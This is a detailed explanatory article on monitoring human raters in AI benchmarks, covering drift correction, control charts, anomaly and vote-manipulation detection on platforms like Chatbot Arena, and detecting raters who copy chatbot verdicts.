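Suppose the share in one model's pairs rises from 14% in January to 20% in May, while the share in the other pairs rises by 5.5 points. Subtracting 5.5 points gives a corrected May figure of 14.5%, which leaves half a point of the rise unexplained. The second step leaves out the model's own pairs because including them would subtract part of the model's own change from itself.

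Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month. Afterwards the average was 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

The result shows that most of the drift was common to all the models. It doesn't show that the voters caused it, because if prompts had become harder in general, that would also affect every pair and disappear in the same way. This method requires organisers to keep some frozen models in the benchmark after newer ones have replaced them. The uncorrected figure is also worth publishing because it includes the effect of people's higher expectations, which matters to readers who want to know how satisfied people are today.

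### Using anchor items

Even when a model is frozen, its scores can change because it receives new prompts. An anchor item keeps both the prompt and the answer the same, so a change in its score has fewer possible explanations.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) used anchors to test an AI system that proposes research ideas. In each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, 63 researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea written by a person. The human idea was the same in both rounds, and the participants did not know it would return. Between rounds, the team used the first ratings to adjust how the system selected ideas.

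Raters scored the AI ideas 0.29 points higher in the second round on a scale from 0 to 10, but they also scored the anchor, a set of unchanged human ideas, 0.44 points higher. The higher AI scores alone were therefore not evidence of improvement. Subtracting each rater's change on the anchor from their change on the AI ideas left −0.16 points.

The correction was too imprecise to rule out an improvement in the system. The 95% interval for the corrected change ran from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. Even the rise in the anchor scores could have been chance, since its interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero. A single anchor is even weaker evidence of change in an individual. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one researcher's score would have to move by about 4.4 points to be confident that the researcher's view had changed.

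The paper recommends using several anchors per person. Five anchors would have reduced the standard error of the average change from 0.28 to about 0.13, if a person's errors on different items are independent. More anchors lengthen the task and can tire the raters, so an organiser can spread them over several sessions.

Raters may also remember an anchor. One solution is to prepare two sets of anchors, randomly divide the raters into two groups, and swap the sets between periods. The first group judges set 1 in March and set 2 in June, and the second group does the reverse. No rater sees the same item twice, but both sets receive ratings in both months. This design measures drift in the pool of raters, not in each individual.

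An organiser who has no anchors can create some from saved answers. Current raters score a sample of old answers, and analysts compare the new scores with the original ones. Educational testing organisations call this trend scoring. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, studied how the choice of sample affects the comparison. Choosing equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring answers can create the appearance of drift.

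Suppose 90% of the old answers were good, and both the original and the current raters judge 90% of answers correctly. The original raters passed 82% of the answers and failed 18%, and half of the failed answers were good. The organiser selects 50 passed and 50 failed answers to be rated again. The current raters pass about 45 of the first group and 25 of the second, or 70% of the whole sample. They seem far more lenient than the original raters, who passed 50% of it, although the standard is the same. The pass rate rises because many of the original fails were mistakes, and the second rating corrects some of them.

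A random sample of the old answers avoids this problem. If the organiser has already chosen equal numbers from the two groups, weighting each group by its original share gives the right answer: 0.82 × 89% + 0.18 × 50% = 82%. According to *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, this weighting corrects the average, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

### A control chart for the pool

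Gold accuracy moves a little every week by chance. A control chart, a tool from manufacturing, shows how much movement to expect. The organiser plots each week's accuracy around a centre line, usually the average from an initial period when the ratings were known to be sound, and investigates any point outside two limits. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual limits for a proportion:

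p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the normal accuracy and n is the number of gold items in the period. The square root is the standard error, which statisticians write as sigma, so these are called three-sigma limits.

If the pool is normally 90% accurate and completes 200 gold items a week, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The lower limit is three standard errors below 90%, or 83.6%. If the pool's true accuracy falls to 80%, the chart raises an alarm in about nine weeks out of ten. If it falls to 85%, the chance of an alarm is only about three in ten each week, so the organiser may wait several weeks for one.

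The formula assumes the results are independent. If every rater sees the same few gold items in a week, one unusually hard item lowers the whole pool's accuracy and can cause a false alarm. Giving each rater a different selection of gold items reduces this risk.

For a single rater with 10 gold items a week, the standard error is 9.5 points and the lower limit is about 61%. The chart therefore raises an alarm only when the rater gets six or fewer right. A rater whose accuracy has fallen to 80% scores that low in 12% of weeks, so the alarm takes eight weeks on average to go off.

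### Cumulative sums for individual raters

Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that such a chart is slow to detect changes because it uses only the current point. Three weeks at seven out of ten are more worrying than one, but the chart treats each week separately. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total, so small, lasting changes add up.

Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe the calculation for surgeons, whose operations either do or don't lead to a serious complication. For raters, the event is a wrong answer on a gold item. The organiser chooses a normal error rate, θ₀, and a rate worth detecting, θ₁. Each result then changes the total by

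- ln(θ₁ / θ₀) for a wrong answer
- ln((1 − θ₁) / (1 − θ₀)) for a right answer.

The total starts at zero and never goes below it, so a long good period can't offset a later decline. With a normal error rate of 10% and a target of detecting 20%, a wrong answer adds 0.69 and a right answer subtracts 0.12. The ratio is about six to one, so the organiser can add 6 points for a wrong answer, subtract 1 for a right one, and investigate when the total reaches a limit such as 28. A rater with 90% accuracy loses 0.3 points per item on average and stays near zero, while one with 80% accuracy gains 0.4 and eventually reaches the limit.

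Cordier and colleagues judge a limit by its average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. The next table converts this to weeks for a rater given 10 gold items a week.

| True accuracy | Average wait with the weekly chart | Average wait with the CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (false alarm) | 78 weeks | 72 weeks |
| 85% | 20 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 80% | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |

The CUSUM detects the smaller decline seven weeks sooner, with a similar rate of false alarms. But it still takes over a month to detect a rater whose error rate has doubled. An organiser who needs to detect such changes sooner has to pay for more gold items.

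False alarms also accumulate across raters. In a pool of 50 sound raters, a limit of 28 produces about two false alarms every three weeks. Raising the limit to 48 cuts false alarms to roughly a tenth of that rate but increases the average time to detect 80% accuracy to about 11 weeks.

The right setting for the chart depends on which errors matter. *Achieving Lumbar Epidural Block Competency in Inexperienced Trainees*, a study of medical training, treated a failure rate of 10% as acceptable and 30% as unacceptable. With those rates, a wrong answer would raise the chart about four times as much as a right one lowers it. A chart set this way is designed to detect large declines and is slower to detect small ones.

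### Shifts in the distribution of ratings

Gold items cover only a small part of the work. The organiser can also compare the distribution of all ratings between periods, which costs nothing extra. Suppose that there are 1,000 votes in each period and the share of "both are bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, as it did in the fourteen Arena pairs. A chi-squared test compares the actual counts with those expected if the share had stayed the same. For each count, it calculates

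(observed − expected)² / expected

and adds up the results. The two periods have 155 and 233 "both are bad" votes, where 194 would be expected in each. They have 845 and 767 other votes, where 806 would be expected. The total is 19.5. Any value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the shift is very unlikely to be luck.

The result depends heavily on the number of votes. With 100 votes in each period, the same shift gives a value of 1.9 and raises no alarm. With 100,000 votes, a change from 17.0% to 17.5% gives 8.8 and raises an alarm, although half a percentage point may not matter.

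The population stability index measures the size of a shift instead. It comes from banking, where, as *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* explains, analysts use it to check whether borrowers still fall into the same risk groups as when the bank designed its scoring system. For each category, the organiser calculates

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

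and adds up the results. By custom, a total below 0.1 means little change and a total above 0.25 means a major one.

For the fourteen Arena pairs, the "both are bad" category contributes 0.078 × ln(0.233 / 0.155), or 0.032, to the index. All other votes contribute −0.078 × ln(0.767 / 0.845), or 0.008. The total is 0.04, well below the alarm level, even though the "both are bad" share has grown by half. That share would have to reach about 28% for the index to rise to 0.1.

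The usual alarm level can also be too sensitive. With 50 ratings per period on a five-point scale, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.16, so applying the 0.1 limit to individual raters would flag most of them. It is better to base the alarm on a shift that would change the benchmark's conclusions, such as three percentage points in the "both are bad" share.

The index is more useful when the distribution of scores changes but the average does not. Suppose a rater used each score from 1 to 5 equally often in March. In June, the rater gives 40% of answers a 3, 20% a 2, 20% a 4, 10% a 1 and 10% a 5. The average is still 3, but the index is 0.28. The rater may have started to avoid the ends of the scale, perhaps to save the effort of justifying extreme scores.

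### Telling the causes apart

Raw scores can shift because the raters, the models or the prompts have changed. Looking at which indicators changed together usually narrows down the cause, provided that the gold and anchor items stay the same.

| What changed | Gold accuracy | Agreement | Anchor scores | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater became careless | Falls for that rater | Falls for that rater | More erratic for that rater | Hardly move |
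| The whole pool became careless | Falls | Falls | More erratic | Gaps between models shrink |
| The whole pool became stricter | Steady on clear cases | Mostly steady | Fall | Fall |
| Stricter recruits joined | Steady on clear cases | Falls between old and new raters | Lower for recruits only | Fall |
| The models improved | Steady | May change with the mix of verdicts | Steady | Rise |
| The prompts became harder | Steady | Often falls | Steady | Usually fall |

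If raters have reinterpreted one criterion of a rubric, only the anchor scores for that criterion change. A new rating screen can also change the anchor scores, so the organiser should check the log for changes to the screen or the instructions before attributing the change to the raters.

Raters' standards can change even when raw scores stay steady. The share of all Arena votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved enough that a typical model from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from the first. Voters had become harsher, which roughly cancelled out the improvement in answers, so an organiser who watched only the overall share would have missed both changes.

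The table can't always distinguish a worse model from harder prompts, because both lower the raw scores and leave the anchor scores unchanged. Suppose a model averages 4.0 in March and 3.7 in June, and the anchor scores are steady. The organiser can run the saved March version on the June prompts and have the current raters judge its answers blind alongside the June version's. If the March version also averages 3.7, the prompts have become harder, but if it still averages 4.0, the model has become worse.

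## Finding anomalous raters and votes

The control charts for drift depend on gold items, which an open platform such as Arena doesn't have. But any benchmark can log who voted, when, and for which model, and an organiser can search this log for unusual behaviour without using any rating time.

### Behavioural signals

Psychologists have long looked for careless answers in surveys. *Careless responding detection revisited* compares 14 indirect signs of carelessness, which fall into three groups: short response times, too little variation and inconsistency. The organiser of a benchmark can also look at prompts and accounts, but any of these signs can have an innocent explanation.

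| Signal | What it may show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very short times | The rater did not read the answers | A fast reader, or an obviously broken answer |
| Repeated or patterned answers | Clicking without judging | A batch in which most answers are good |
| Nearly always choosing one side | Ignoring the content | Too few votes to tell, or a habit of the whole pool |
| The same prompt many times | A script, or a bored visitor | A popular test question |
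| Accounts with one address or matching votes | One person posing as several | A shared office or home connection |
| A burst of votes | An organised campaign | The release of a new model |

For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories, with about 450 words per story. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Even if the six ratings took no time, the fastest rater must have read about 500 words a minute, roughly double an ordinary reading speed. But the paper explains that this rater was a professional reader who had completed a degree course in English, and they kept the same pace throughout. Leaving this rater out changed the results no more than leaving out some much slower raters, so the researchers kept the ratings. The steady pace alone would have been weak evidence of careful reading,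 because someone who skims every pair also keeps a steady pace.

### Time limits from the pool's own distribution

A time limit has to allow for the length of the task. Suppose raters take a median of 40 seconds on pairs of answers with 200 words in total, and 150 seconds on pairs with 900. A fixed limit of 20 seconds is half the normal time for a short pair, so it catches some efficient raters. On the long pairs, it misses someone who spends 30 seconds and would have to read 1,800 words a minute. The organiser can avoid both errors in five steps:

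1. Sort the items into bands by the number of words to read.
2. Find the pool's median time in each band.
3. Divide the time of each rating by the median for its band.
4. Mark the rating as fast if the result is below a chosen fraction, such as 0.3.
5. Flag raters whose share of fast ratings is far above the pool's.

With a fraction of 0.3, the limits are 12 seconds for the short pairs and 45 seconds for the long ones. The fifth step uses the share of fast ratings because a single fast rating may only mean that one of the answers was blank.

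The limit can come from the data if the times form two groups. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers and not a benchmark, found two such groups among 379 responses from an open community channel. It set a limit by fitting a mixture of two log-normal curves, which are bell curves on the logarithm of the time. It excluded 251 of those responses, but none from the participants recruited through Prolific.

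Suppose that 80% of rating times come from careful raters with a median of 60 seconds and 20% from rushed raters with a median of 8, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural log scale. A time of 18 seconds is then equally likely to come from either group. A cutoff there flags about 1% of the careful ratings and misses about 5% of the rushed ones. The program will fit two curves even if the pool has only one kind of rater, so the organiser should first plot the times and check for two humps.

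It also helps to check whether answers below the limit make less sense. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* compared how "anxious" and how "relaxed" students said they felt. These answers normally move in opposite directions, but the relationship almost vanished in questionnaires completed at one second per item or faster. An organiser with gold items can similarly look for the speed at which accuracy falls towards chance.

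### Runs, sides and linked accounts

*More than just noise* defines the long-string index as the longest run of identical answers a person gives. Longer runs become more likely by chance as a person gives more answers. If each model appears equally often on the left and right, about 9% of honest raters who cast 100 votes will choose the same side ten times in a row, as will 62% of those who cast 1,000. On a five-point scale where 80% of answers deserve a 5, most careful raters will give ten 5s in a row within 100 ratings. *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* cites one recommendation to flag runs longer than seven, but also cites a warning from Johnson, who introduced the index, that the cut-off is hard to determine.

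The share of votes for one side is easier to interpret. An honest rater who picks a winner 50 times should choose the left answer about 25 times, and has only about a 0.3% chance of choosing it fewer than 15 or more than 35 times. With eight votes, one honest rater in 128 will choose the same side every time. A rater who alternates between left and right passes both this check and the check for long runs, so the organiser should also count how often each rater chooses the same side twice in a row.

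The pool's average split between the two answer positions is a better baseline than 50% for finding raters who favour one side. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a platform where researchers compare AI answers to scientific questions, had an almost even split, with 9,107 votes for answer A and 9,392 for answer B. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that votes leaned towards the left-hand model in comparisons Arena had inserted into ordinary chats, and Arena corrected the scores for this bias. A check that expected an even split there would have flagged some voters for a bias that was common across the pool.

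Matching votes can reveal linked accounts if the accounts judged the same items. Suppose raters in a pool of 50 normally agree 80% of the time. The chance that two independent raters agree on all of 40 shared items is about 0.013%, and with 1,225 possible pairs of raters, the organiser would expect 0.16 such pairs by luck. One perfect match is therefore worth investigating, although it would be much less surprising if the 40 items were unusually easy. This check doesn't work where each visitor writes their own prompt and nobody else votes on it. A shared network address is weaker evidence, since colleagues often have the same one.

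Arena removes some votes on duplicate prompts without deciding whether the voters were dishonest. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) of Arena, then called LMArena, describes a filter that limits the number of votes kept on the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the voter tried to find out which model was answering, because those votes are no longer blind. It affects less than 4% of votes.

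Ordinary events often cause bursts of votes. Chiang and colleagues reported one to two thousand votes a day on Arena, with spikes when new models or leaderboard updates appeared. The organiser can compare votes from new and established accounts within a burst. If the new model wins 70% of 400 votes from accounts created that day and 58% of 600 votes from older accounts, the gap is almost four standard errors, too large to be luck. The votes may still be honest, since a launch attracts people who already like the company's models or who ask different questions.

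Each signal misses some kinds of carelessness, so organisers can apply several in sequence. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* describes such a procedure for surveys. It first removes people with extremely short response times, then those with long runs of the same answer, and finally those whose combination of answers is far from the norm. The paper notes that no cut-offs suit every questionnaire. Each added check also produces more false alarms. Three independent checks that each flag 1% of sound raters will together flag about 3% of them.

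### The Chatbot Arena test

Chiang and colleagues designed a test that uses only the votes. It compares a user's choices with those of earlier voters who saw the same two models, though usually with different prompts. The test puts the two models in each pair in a fixed order that has nothing to do with their positions on the screen. It then works as follows:

1. For each vote, count how many past votes on that pair were at least as favourable to the second model.
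2. Add 1 to this count and divide by the number of past votes plus 1. The result is the vote's p-value.
3. After j votes, combine the p-values by Fisher's method: M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ).
4. At five random points between the 1st and the 100th vote, compare M with a limit from the chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. Flag the user if M reaches the limit at any of them.

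Suppose there are 99 past votes on a pair and nine of them favour the second model. A new user who votes for the second model gets a p-value of (9 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.1. One such vote is unremarkable, but if the user casts ten votes, each with a p-value of 0.1, M is −2 × 10 × ln 0.1, or 46.1.

The limit depends on alpha, the highest chance of falsely flagging an honest user that the organiser will accept. Five tests give five chances of a false flag, so each test uses alpha/5. With an alpha of 0.1, each test uses 0.02, and the limit for ten votes, or 20 degrees of freedom, is 35.0. The user's 46.1 exceeds this limit, so the test flags them if one of the five testing points falls on the tenth vote. The points are random so that a dishonest user can't plan around them.

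The test is one-sided. Every past vote is at least as favourable to the second model as a vote for the first, so a vote for the first model always has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to M. If all ten of the user's choices were unpopular but only five were for the second model, M would be 23.0, well below 35.0. Someone who always voted for the first model would never be flagged, however unpopular that model was. An organiser can fix this by using past votes to put the more popular model first in every pair.

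Even with this change, the test is poor at detecting random votes. If the more popular model in each pair wins 80% of the time, then after 50 votes M averages about 32 for an honest user, 80 for one who tosses a coin and 161 for one who always picks the less popular model. The limit is 131, so the test usually catches only the last of these. To find careless voters, Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. But this method needs many votes from each user.

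The Chatbot Arena test also assumes that honest users share the same preferences. If one model is better than another only in Turkish, and most past votes came from English prompts, a Turkish speaker who honestly votes for it will get a low p-value every time. Comparing votes only with others in the same language would solve this problem, but each comparison would use fewer past votes.

### What the test caught and missed

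To evaluate the test, Chiang and colleagues read prompts and picked out 25 anomalous users, who had typed "hi" a hundred times, for example, or entered garbled text. They compared them with 25 users who had cast at least 50 votes and whose prompts looked normal. With an alpha of 0.1, the results were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 |

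The test flagged 13 of the 25 anomalous users, or 52%, and 1 of the 25 normal users. A true positive rate normally means the share of anomalous users caught, but the 90% that Chiang and colleagues report corresponds to the share of flagged users who were anomalous, 13 of 14. Similarly, their true negative rate of 60–70% matches the share of unflagged users who were normal, 24 of 36. They found that the missed users did not always behave abnormally, which made them harder to detect.

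Half the users in this evaluation were anomalous, which made the flags look more reliable than they would be on a real platform. If 2% of 10,000 users were anomalous, the test would flag 52% of those 200, or 104. It would also flag 4% of the 9,800 normal users, or 392, so only 104 of the 496 flags, about one in five, would be correct.

Even this estimate is very uncertain, because the 4% comes from one false flag among 25 people. The 95% confidence interval for the false-flag rate runs from 0.1% to 20%. Across that range, the share of flags that are right would fall from 91% to 5%. An organiser should test the method on several hundred users whose behaviour someone has checked by hand before relying on it.

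The test does not check most users with few votes. Arena had fewer than three votes per user at the time, and five random points between 1 and 100 include one of the first three votes only 14% of the time. *SciArena* adopted the test for its public votes in 2025, but describes choosing the five points from the votes a user has already cast, which would work better for users with few votes.

*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a different test, used on a platform that ranks models for generating 3D objects. The platform requires users to log in and flags those who disagree with the consensus so often that the probability of doing so by chance is below 0.00001. This strict limit protects honest users, and it flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. But the median user had cast only eight votes. If honest users disagree with the consensus a quarter of the time, the probability that one disagrees on all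 eight votes is 0.000015, which is above the limit, so a user who did this would not be flagged. A user who votes at random would typically need to cast about 70 votes before being flagged, and only 3.7% of users had cast more than 50.

Ebert nevertheless presents the result as "99.75% user authenticity". The 31 flagged accounts are 0.38% of the total, which would leave 99.62%, and most of the others had too few votes for the test to be informative.

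### Defences against vote manipulation

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that about a thousand dishonest votes could shift a simulated version of Arena's leaderboard. Arena already had bot protection, malicious-user detection, and limits on how quickly people could vote. It began adding logins and reCAPTCHA while working with the researchers.

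Bot protection and rate limits reduce the number of dishonest votes that arrive, while tests on voting patterns can help find those that get through. Requiring logins helps with both, because it makes new identities harder to create and connects each person's votes over time. But it also discourages casual visitors, whose votes an open leaderboard depends on.

### Reading an anomaly rate

The anomaly rate, or the share flagged, depends on the detector as well as on the raters. In the mood survey of university students, three cut-offs for too little variation in a person's answers flagged 10.1%, 1.2% and 0.7% of the same questionnaires.

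False flags can also hide a real change. At its measured error rates, the Chatbot Arena test would flag 4% of users in a pool with no anomalous users. It would flag 5.0% if 2% of users were anomalous, and only 5.9% if that share doubled to 4%. In a pool of 1,000 users, flags would rise from about 50 to 59, which could easily be chance.

A clear rise in the anomaly rate may mean that the raters have become worse, but it also commonly results from a change in the task or in the users. In September 2025, after a new image model brought more people to the platform, LMArena noticed users asking for pictures in comparisons where the models could only reply in text. Those votes were of little use for ranking, but the users were not necessarily careless. Longer tasks can also lead to more long pauses, and new users can appear anomalous because their tastes differ from those of the past voters a test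 compares them with.

The second is a change in the detector. According to Zhao and colleagues' account of Arena's filters, the duplicate filter covered the most common 0.1% of prompts in 2024 and 0.5% by July 2025. Arena added a filter for users with anomalous voting patterns in September 2025 and began to apply its filters more consistently in January 2026. Each of these changes could alter the share of removed votes even if the voters stayed the same.

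To separate the explanations, the organiser can keep old versions of the detector and run them on new data. Suppose the rate rises from 3% to 6% in a month when the organiser added long coding tasks and tightened the detector's time limit. The old detector gives 4% on the new month's data, so two points of the increase come from the tighter limit. If it gives 3% on the tasks that appeared in both months, the remaining point probably comes from the coding tasks, and there is no sign that the raters got worse.

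A low rate does not prove that the data are sound either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), excluding raters flagged for giving the same answer throughout moved one of the main estimates only from 0.339 to 0.343. Close leaderboards are more sensitive to small changes in the data. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, which covers the research behind *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, reports that removing less than 0.3% of the ratings can change the top-ranked model on most platforms. The researchers looked for the most influential ratings, so the same number of random errors would usually do much less harm.

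Checking randomly chosen votes by hand gives a better idea of what the detector misses. Three SciArena researchers reviewed 150 public votes and felt able to judge 133. They considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 (9.0%) wrong. The share of careless votes could be higher, because a random choice between two answers is right about half the time. If all 12 wrong votes came from people choosing at random, about 18% of the votes would be random. But some of the 12 may have been honest mistakes, and there is no way to tell which from the votes alone.

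## Detecting raters who let an AI do the rating

Careless raters usually become less accurate or less consistent, which the organiser can measure. A rater who pastes each item into a chatbot can copy its verdict within seconds and may become more accurate and consistent, because the chatbot usually gives the same verdict on a repeated item and may get more gold items right than the rater would.

Suppose ten raters each judge 85% of pass-or-fail items correctly and make independent mistakes, so any two of them agree about 75% of the time. Four of them then start copying verdicts from the same chatbot. The chatbot is right 92% of the time, and two people who ask it about the same item get the same verdict 97% of the time. The pool's average accuracy on gold items rises from 85% to 88%, and average agreement between pairs of raters rises from 75% to 80%, even though only six people are still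 judging the items themselves.

Benchmark organisers could get a chatbot's ratings directly for much less money. They pay people because human preferences and expertise may differ from a model's, and because developers need human ratings to test LLM judges. If raters copy their ratings from a model similar to the judge, that test largely compares the model with itself.

### Dismissals from OpenAI projects

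*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report, draws on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous OpenAI contractors, who worked on projects that can include more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor shared what appeared to be their own termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

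Some contractors review other contractors' work, and part of their job is to catch AI use. A document tells them not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because such tools are unreliable. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell the people they review why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, the agency that hired two of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using LLMs to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

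Much of this work is used for training rather than benchmarks. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers so that OpenAI can improve them. The article gives no figure for how many people used AI or how many the reviewers wrongly accused, but it shows that contracts and human reviewers don't stop AI use, even when raters can lose their jobs for it.

### How common AI use is

The best recent estimates come from online surveys with written answers, not from benchmark ratings. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone both copied a passage from the survey and pasted outside text, pasted text at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. These rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk,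 although both groups had approval rates above 98%.

The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed typing records from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. A similar share, about 9%, submitted answers they had apparently not typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used an LLM to write summaries.

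AI agents, which can operate a web page without a person, seem to have been rare on Prolific. One check in Celebi, Exley and colleagues' *Mission Possible* (2026) required respondents to type four numbers shown in a short video. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific respondents passed this check, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs. Even if every real person passed, agents of this kind could have made up only about 2.4% of the respondents. But newer agents may do better, and a person who watches the video can still use a chatbot for everything else.

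Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, gives a similar figure from a comparison of ten platforms with 5,200 participants. Suspected agents made up 1% or less on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Prolific has a commercial interest in this result. The study's real LLM agents also matched or beat average human scores on nearly every quality measure, so the low rate could partly reflect undetected agents.

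None of these studies measured AI use by benchmark raters. The rate may be lower in a benchmark because clicking on the better answer takes less effort than writing an essay, or higher because reading two long answers takes more. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds, 58 of whom had used crowds to evaluate model outputs. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI use at least once, but this does not show what share of raters used AI.

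### Why detectors and suspicious reviewers fall short

AI-text detectors use a text's wording to estimate whether a model wrote it, so they can't help when raters only click on the better answer. Xu and Malkin cite research that found detectors unreliable even on longer texts, and a rater's justification is often only a sentence or two. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 researchers had noticed AI use, but only five of them used a detector.

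Human reviewers make mistakes too. Two researchers in Xu and Malkin's study independently judged whether answers looked AI-written. Of the participants they suspected, 80% had also triggered the copy-and-paste or self-report rules. But they considered 11 flagged participants genuine and suspected six whom the rules had not flagged. Nobody knows which judgements were right, because the study had no proof of who had used AI.

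Working speed is also an unreliable sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers, 28 had treated unusually fast work as a sign, but the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users are faster.

Suspected AI users were more accurate than other participants in one study and less accurate in another. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research*, participants who had apparently not typed their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a reading check, compared with 91% of the other participants. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the participants not under suspicion came from Prolific, so the gap may reflect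 the platforms more than AI use. Some participants may also have used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked through the rest. A rater may therefore be using AI whether their accuracy on gold items is high or low.

All of a rater's answers together give more evidence of AI use than one answer does. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) finds that AI use shows in patterns across a respondent's full set of answers as well as in individual ones. In a benchmark, one such pattern would be several raters changing their verdicts on the same kind of item in the same week, after a vendor has updated a popular chatbot.

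### What happens when raters see an AI's suggestion

Some organisers show raters an AI's verdict and ask them to check it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this practice in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The annotators labelled themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated, in excerpts from community conversations. This task is about as subjective as rating model outputs. In the main part of the experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, either unaided or with suggestions from an LLM.

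The suggestions did not save time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although the assisted annotators also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted annotators felt more confident, but the share who failed checks of basic understanding did not change significantly.

Seeing GPT-4's suggestions moved the annotators' labels strongly towards the model's. A majority of annotators chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without the suggestions, but 81% to 87% when they saw them, depending on how the screen presented them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. An organiser who looked only at agreement would have thought the assisted annotators were better.

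Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of human labels. The average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. On one label, about health education and support, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

The assisted labels were not necessarily worse, since some suggestions may have reminded annotators of themes they had overlooked. But GPT-4 had influenced the labels used to score it, so its higher F1 is not independent evidence that it labels well. Benchmark organisers should therefore collect ratings before showing raters any AI verdict, especially one from a model under test.

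### Peer prediction with the AI's verdict accounted for

Peer prediction is a family of methods that score a rater by how well their answers predict other people's, without needing a right answer. Ordinary versions fail when several raters copy the same chatbot, because the copiers predict one another very well. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, count only the agreement that remains after accounting for an AI's own verdicts. For verdicts with two options, the method works as follows:

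1. Ask an AI to judge the items, or a sample of them.
2. Group the items by the AI's verdict.
3. Take an item that the rater judged, and choose another rater who judged it too. Add one point if their verdicts match.
4. Choose a different item from the same group that the other rater judged. Subtract one point if that verdict matches the first rater's verdict on the original item.
5. Repeat this for the rater's other items and average the results, weighting each group by its share of all the items.

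The subtraction removes agreement that comes only from following the AI or from favouring one verdict.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and the organiser's AI picks answer A in 50 pairs and answer B in the other 50. Ana and Ben judge for themselves. Within each set of 50, each of them makes the same choice as the AI on 70% of the pairs, and they agree with each other on 80%. Chloe and Dan copy the AI's choice every time.

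| Raters compared | Match on the same item | Match on different items in one group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| Chloe and Ben | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Chloe and Dan | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The 58% is the chance that Ana and Ben both agree with the AI on unrelated items (0.7 × 0.7) plus the chance that both disagree with it (0.3 × 0.3). Chloe and Dan have the highest ordinary agreement but score 0, as would someone who clicked at random. If Ana copied the AI on a random half of her items, her score with Ben would fall to 0.11.

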